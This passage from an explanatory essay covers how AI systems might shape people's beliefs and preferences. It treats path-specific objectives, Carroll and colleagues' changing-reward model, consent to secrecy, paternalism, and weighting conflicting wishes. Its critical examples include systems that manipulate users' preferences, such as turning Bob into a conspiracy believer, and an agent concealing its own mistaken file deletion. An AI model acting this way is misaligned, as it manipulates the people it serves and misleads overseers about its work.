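The method also needs a correct causal diagram and some way to observe the delicate part, which is hard when that part is a belief. When effects build up over several steps, experiments alone cannot measure the path-specific effect, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

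The drawback is greater for a system that is supposed to keep people informed. A warning about a wet floor is useful only because it changes what someone believes. If the designer treats all of the woman's beliefs as delicate, the robot predicts whether she will slip as if it had said nothing, so it assigns the warning no value. It then has no reason either to lie to her or to tell her the truth. It would likewise have no reason to keep Ruth's party secret or to tell the patient her prognosis.

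Epistemic preferences and path-specific objectives therefore cannot govern the same beliefs. A designer could use epistemic preferences for beliefs about where the plates are and path-specific objectives for opinions about an election, but many beliefs fall in between. Vaccine safety, for example, is a question of fact that also divides voters. Farquhar and colleagues say that deciding what to treat as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

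### Allowing only influence that the person would endorse

A designer could leave that decision to the person whose beliefs are at stake and allow only influence she would approve of, but the influence may change what she approves of. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that is easier than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier.

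Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process so that the reward function can change. At each step, the person is in a *cognitive state* θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function R_θ. The system's actions can affect θ as well as the physical state. If no policy is best under the reward functions of all the cognitive states she could reach, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and somebody has to choose which reward functions count.

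In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob now wants never to see them, even if he becomes a believer, but as a believer he would always want to see them. He rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the total of his ratings as he gives them gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, so it turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

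Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table shows five of them.

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person as she is at each step | The system changes her so that she gives higher ratings, as with Bob |
| The person as she is at the end | The system can do anything to her that she approves of afterwards |
| The person as she is at the start | The system holds her to views that she might have outgrown |
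| The person as she would have become without the system | The system cannot help her to improve on that, and may still influence her in undesirable ways |
| One version of her that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which version that is |

Recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the first row, because users click based on their state of mind at the time. Standard RLHF resembles the second row, because people compare a model's answers after reading them.

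A system that consults only a person's earlier self may still have reason to influence her. It cannot gain by changing a judgement that it will never consult again, but influencing her may be the best way to give her what she originally wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate being one. If only his initial preferences count, the assistant should make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he is.

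Two more of the objectives restrict the system itself. One forbids it from changing how a person's preferences would have developed, and in most of the examples this makes inaction the only acceptable policy. The other makes it plan only one step ahead, but it would still choose clickbait, because the reward is immediate and the loss of the reader's trust comes later.

The last objective requires unanimity. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

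E[Σₜ R_θ | π] ≥ E[Σₜ R_θ | π_noop] for every reachable θ,

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Every version of the person must consider herself at least as well off with the system as without it. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it cannot improve for any version without making another worse off. Telling a woman where her plates are would probably pass. Showing Bob conspiracy theories would not, and in his case doing nothing is the only policy that does. Carroll and colleagues regard this caution as the method's main weakness. They add that if no action passes, designers should reconsider whether to build the system at all.

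Their formal model also leaves some of the judgement to the reader. They note that telling a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. For example, many people would think the system should encourage Bob to take piano lessons if he dreaded them at first and later loved them.

### Applying endorsement to the four cases

Ruth would probably approve of the secret once she had been to her party, but nobody can ask her beforehand without spoiling it, so the assistant has to predict her answer. It will find out on Saturday whether it was right. The child will also learn the truth one day, and she may then be glad that her parents played along. But the patient may never find out, or may find out too late to use the time she has left. Similarly, the news app's reader can't object to the absence of stories she has never heard of.

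Her approval is therefore weak evidence. A reader who sees only cheerful news may be happy with the app, just as Bob is happy once he believes in the conspiracy. Her approval would be stronger evidence if the app first told her what kind of story it had been leaving out.

Whether to show Ruth her test result also depends on whether the AI system follows her present or later preferences. If she overestimates how much dread the result would cause her, she refuses to see it now but would later be glad to have seen it. Since she can change her mind and look later but can't undo having looked, there is a reason to follow her present preference, though a weaker one if delay would make the disease harder to treat.

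### Consent in advance

Asking people in advance avoids some of this guesswork. Ruth could tell her assistant that it may keep parties and presents secret from her, or the patient could say before her tests how much she wants to hear. Asking then gives nothing away, because there is no secret or diagnosis yet. The news app could let its reader switch off stories about war at weekends. She would know they were missing and could switch them back on.

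Advance consent needs limits. Someone who lets her assistant keep a secret from her has not necessarily agreed to let it lie to her. A right to withdraw consent can also defeat the purpose of giving it in advance, as in Alice's case, where she wanted the assistant to refuse her later requests. When the request is for information, it seems reasonable to follow what the person wants now. The assistant could remind Ruth that she had asked not to see her result, and show it to her if she still wanted it.

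Chakraborti and Kambhampati doubt whether people can ever consent to being deceived, citing the law on medical consent. In Chester v Afshar (2004), a surgeon had not told his patient about a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The court found against him without requiring her to prove that she would have refused the operation had she known. The ruling goes further than the kitchen robot's reward, which would be unaffected by an omission that changed none of the patient's choices.

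### The case against paternalism

Doctors used to openly defend withholding bad news. Chakraborti and Kambhampati quote a Hippocratic text that advises doctors to conceal most things from their patients, because many have got worse after learning about their condition. In the nineteenth century, Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a patient has no more right to all the truth a doctor knows than to all the medicine in the doctor's saddlebag. The same argument could be used to defend an AI system that withholds information from its user. Chakraborti and Kambhampati admit that their own examples of helpful lies are similarly patronising.

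They also give several reasons for caution. A helpful lie is justified only if the liar can be fairly sure of its consequences. Repeated lies cause what the philosopher Sissela Bok called cumulative harm. If patients learn that doctors deceive them, for example, they lose the trust that makes placebos work. Support for withholding the truth has fallen significantly among doctors and patients. A doctor may withhold information temporarily to restore a patient's independence, but people's relationships with machines usually have no such aim.

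Doctors deceive patients mainly to soften bad news or to hide mistakes. Chakraborti and Kambhampati set aside the second reason, but it matters for AI systems that report on their own work. Suppose an agent has mistakenly deleted a user's file and predicts that the news would upset her. If it is allowed to hide bad news for her own good, it is allowed to hide the deletion, and she cannot tell whether it is sparing her feelings or covering up its mistake.

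The hospital's system may still withhold the prognosis from a patient who has asked not to hear it, because the objection is to the system deciding for her. If nobody has asked her how much she would like to know, the system could ask, or arrange for the doctor to ask.

### One person's wish to know and another's privacy

Consent from one person is not enough when information concerns two people. Suppose Ruth is ill and wants to keep her test result from Paul. Because the disease is hereditary, he may have it too, and he would like to know. Her assistant could say nothing, tell him only that he should consider being tested, or tell him her result. The advice to consider being tested gives away part of the secret, because he may guess why he is getting it.

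| | Say nothing | Advise a test | Tell him the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ruth | 0 | −4 | −10 |
| Value to Paul | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Total if Paul's weight is 0.5 | **0** | −1.5 | −6 |
| Total if Paul's weight is 1 | 0 | **1** | −2 |
| Total if Paul's weight is 3 | 0 | 11 | **14** |

Ruth's weight is 1 and both people's wishes are the same in every row. The best total in each row is in bold. The assistant says nothing if Paul's weight is below 0.8, advises a test if it is between 0.8 and 2, and reveals the result if it is above 2.

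The weights also depend on the scale each person uses. Doubling the numbers Paul uses to describe his feelings would have the same effect as doubling his weight, and the assistant would reveal the result at any weight above 1. A system that used people's numbers without adjusting them would favour those who exaggerate.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* suggests that a designer could instead judge each choice by how it affects whoever would be worst off. On the figures above, the assistant would say nothing, because any other choice leaves Ruth below zero. But suppose Paul is already badly off and starts at −9, so that his three values become −9, −4 and −1. The worst-off person then gets −9 if the assistant says nothing, −4 if it advises a test and −10 if it reveals the result, so it advises a test. Paul's starting position would not have changed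 the choice under a weighted sum.

A designer might also decide that nothing can outweigh Ruth's privacy. In the planner with epistemic preferences, the designer would do this by making Paul's ignorance of her result part of the goal, which every plan must achieve. The planner would then keep the result from Paul no matter how much weight his wishes carried, even if he needed the information to save his life.

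### Considerate agents with many people

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* applies such weights to physical effects, in an example with a garden. Alice, Bob and an AI agent all want to reach an exit, and each loses 1 point per step. The shortest path crosses Alice's flowers, and she loses 20 points if someone walks on them. The agent gives itself and Bob a weight of 1.

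- If Alice's weight is 0, the agent walks through the garden.
- If her weight is 1, it goes round.
- If her weight is 10, it spends 50 points on building a fence, which makes Bob go round too.

Keeping Bob off the flowers saves Alice 20 points. If Alice's weight is 1, this doesn't justify a fence with a penalty of 50, but if her weight is 10, the saving counts as 200 and the fence is justified. The weight the designer gives Alice therefore determines where Bob can walk, even though his own weight is the same in all three versions.

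According to the paper, an agent should pursue its goals in a way that contributes to everyone's welfare, and should try to preserve people's ability to pursue their own goals. It need not conform to other people's preferences or to social norms. One version of the reward counts the tasks that others could still begin when the agent has finished. This count depends on the physical state and, as in earlier methods, ignores what people know. For example, someone who doesn't know where the plates are counts as able to lay the table.

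Conflicts can also become easier to resolve over time. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, propose *temporal pluralism*, in which a system serves different people's values at different times. They describe an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten meals, it counts how often each friend has been to a restaurant of the kind she prefers. The score is the product of the counts from every check, so a single zero makes the score zero.

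With two friends and twenty meals, an assistant that alternates between their favourites has counts of 5 and 5 at the first check and 10 and 10 at the second, so it scores 5 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 2,500. If it chooses one friend's favourites for the first ten meals and the other's for the next ten, the final counts are the same, but the score is 10 × 0 × 10 × 10 = 0. With only a check at the end, both schedules would get the same score.

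Taking turns works poorly for secrets. If the assistant respects Ruth's wish this month and Paul's the next, Paul will know her result from then on, and the assistant can no longer respect her wish. Taking turns could work for preferences that recur, such as where to eat or how much detail each member of a household wants in the morning news.

Klassen and colleagues also point out that a group's preferences change, and that an AI system may have a reason to change them, because people who want similar things are easier to satisfy. For example, a restaurant assistant could raise its score by persuading all five friends to like pizza. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds that the standard for judging such a system can vary too, because evaluators from different groups may disagree about whether a test is fair to different views.

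None of these formulas specifies who should set the weights. If Ruth owns the assistant, she can give Paul a weight of zero, and he may never know there was a decision to make. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) argues that pluralistic alignment needs more than another rule for adding up preferences, because people also need grounds to accept the result as legitimate. It proposes that systems represent people's roles, support structured deliberation among different perspectives, record where each view came from, and allow others to audit their behaviour over time. The assistant would then have to record Ruth's role as the patient and Paul's as a relative at risk before anyone set the weights.
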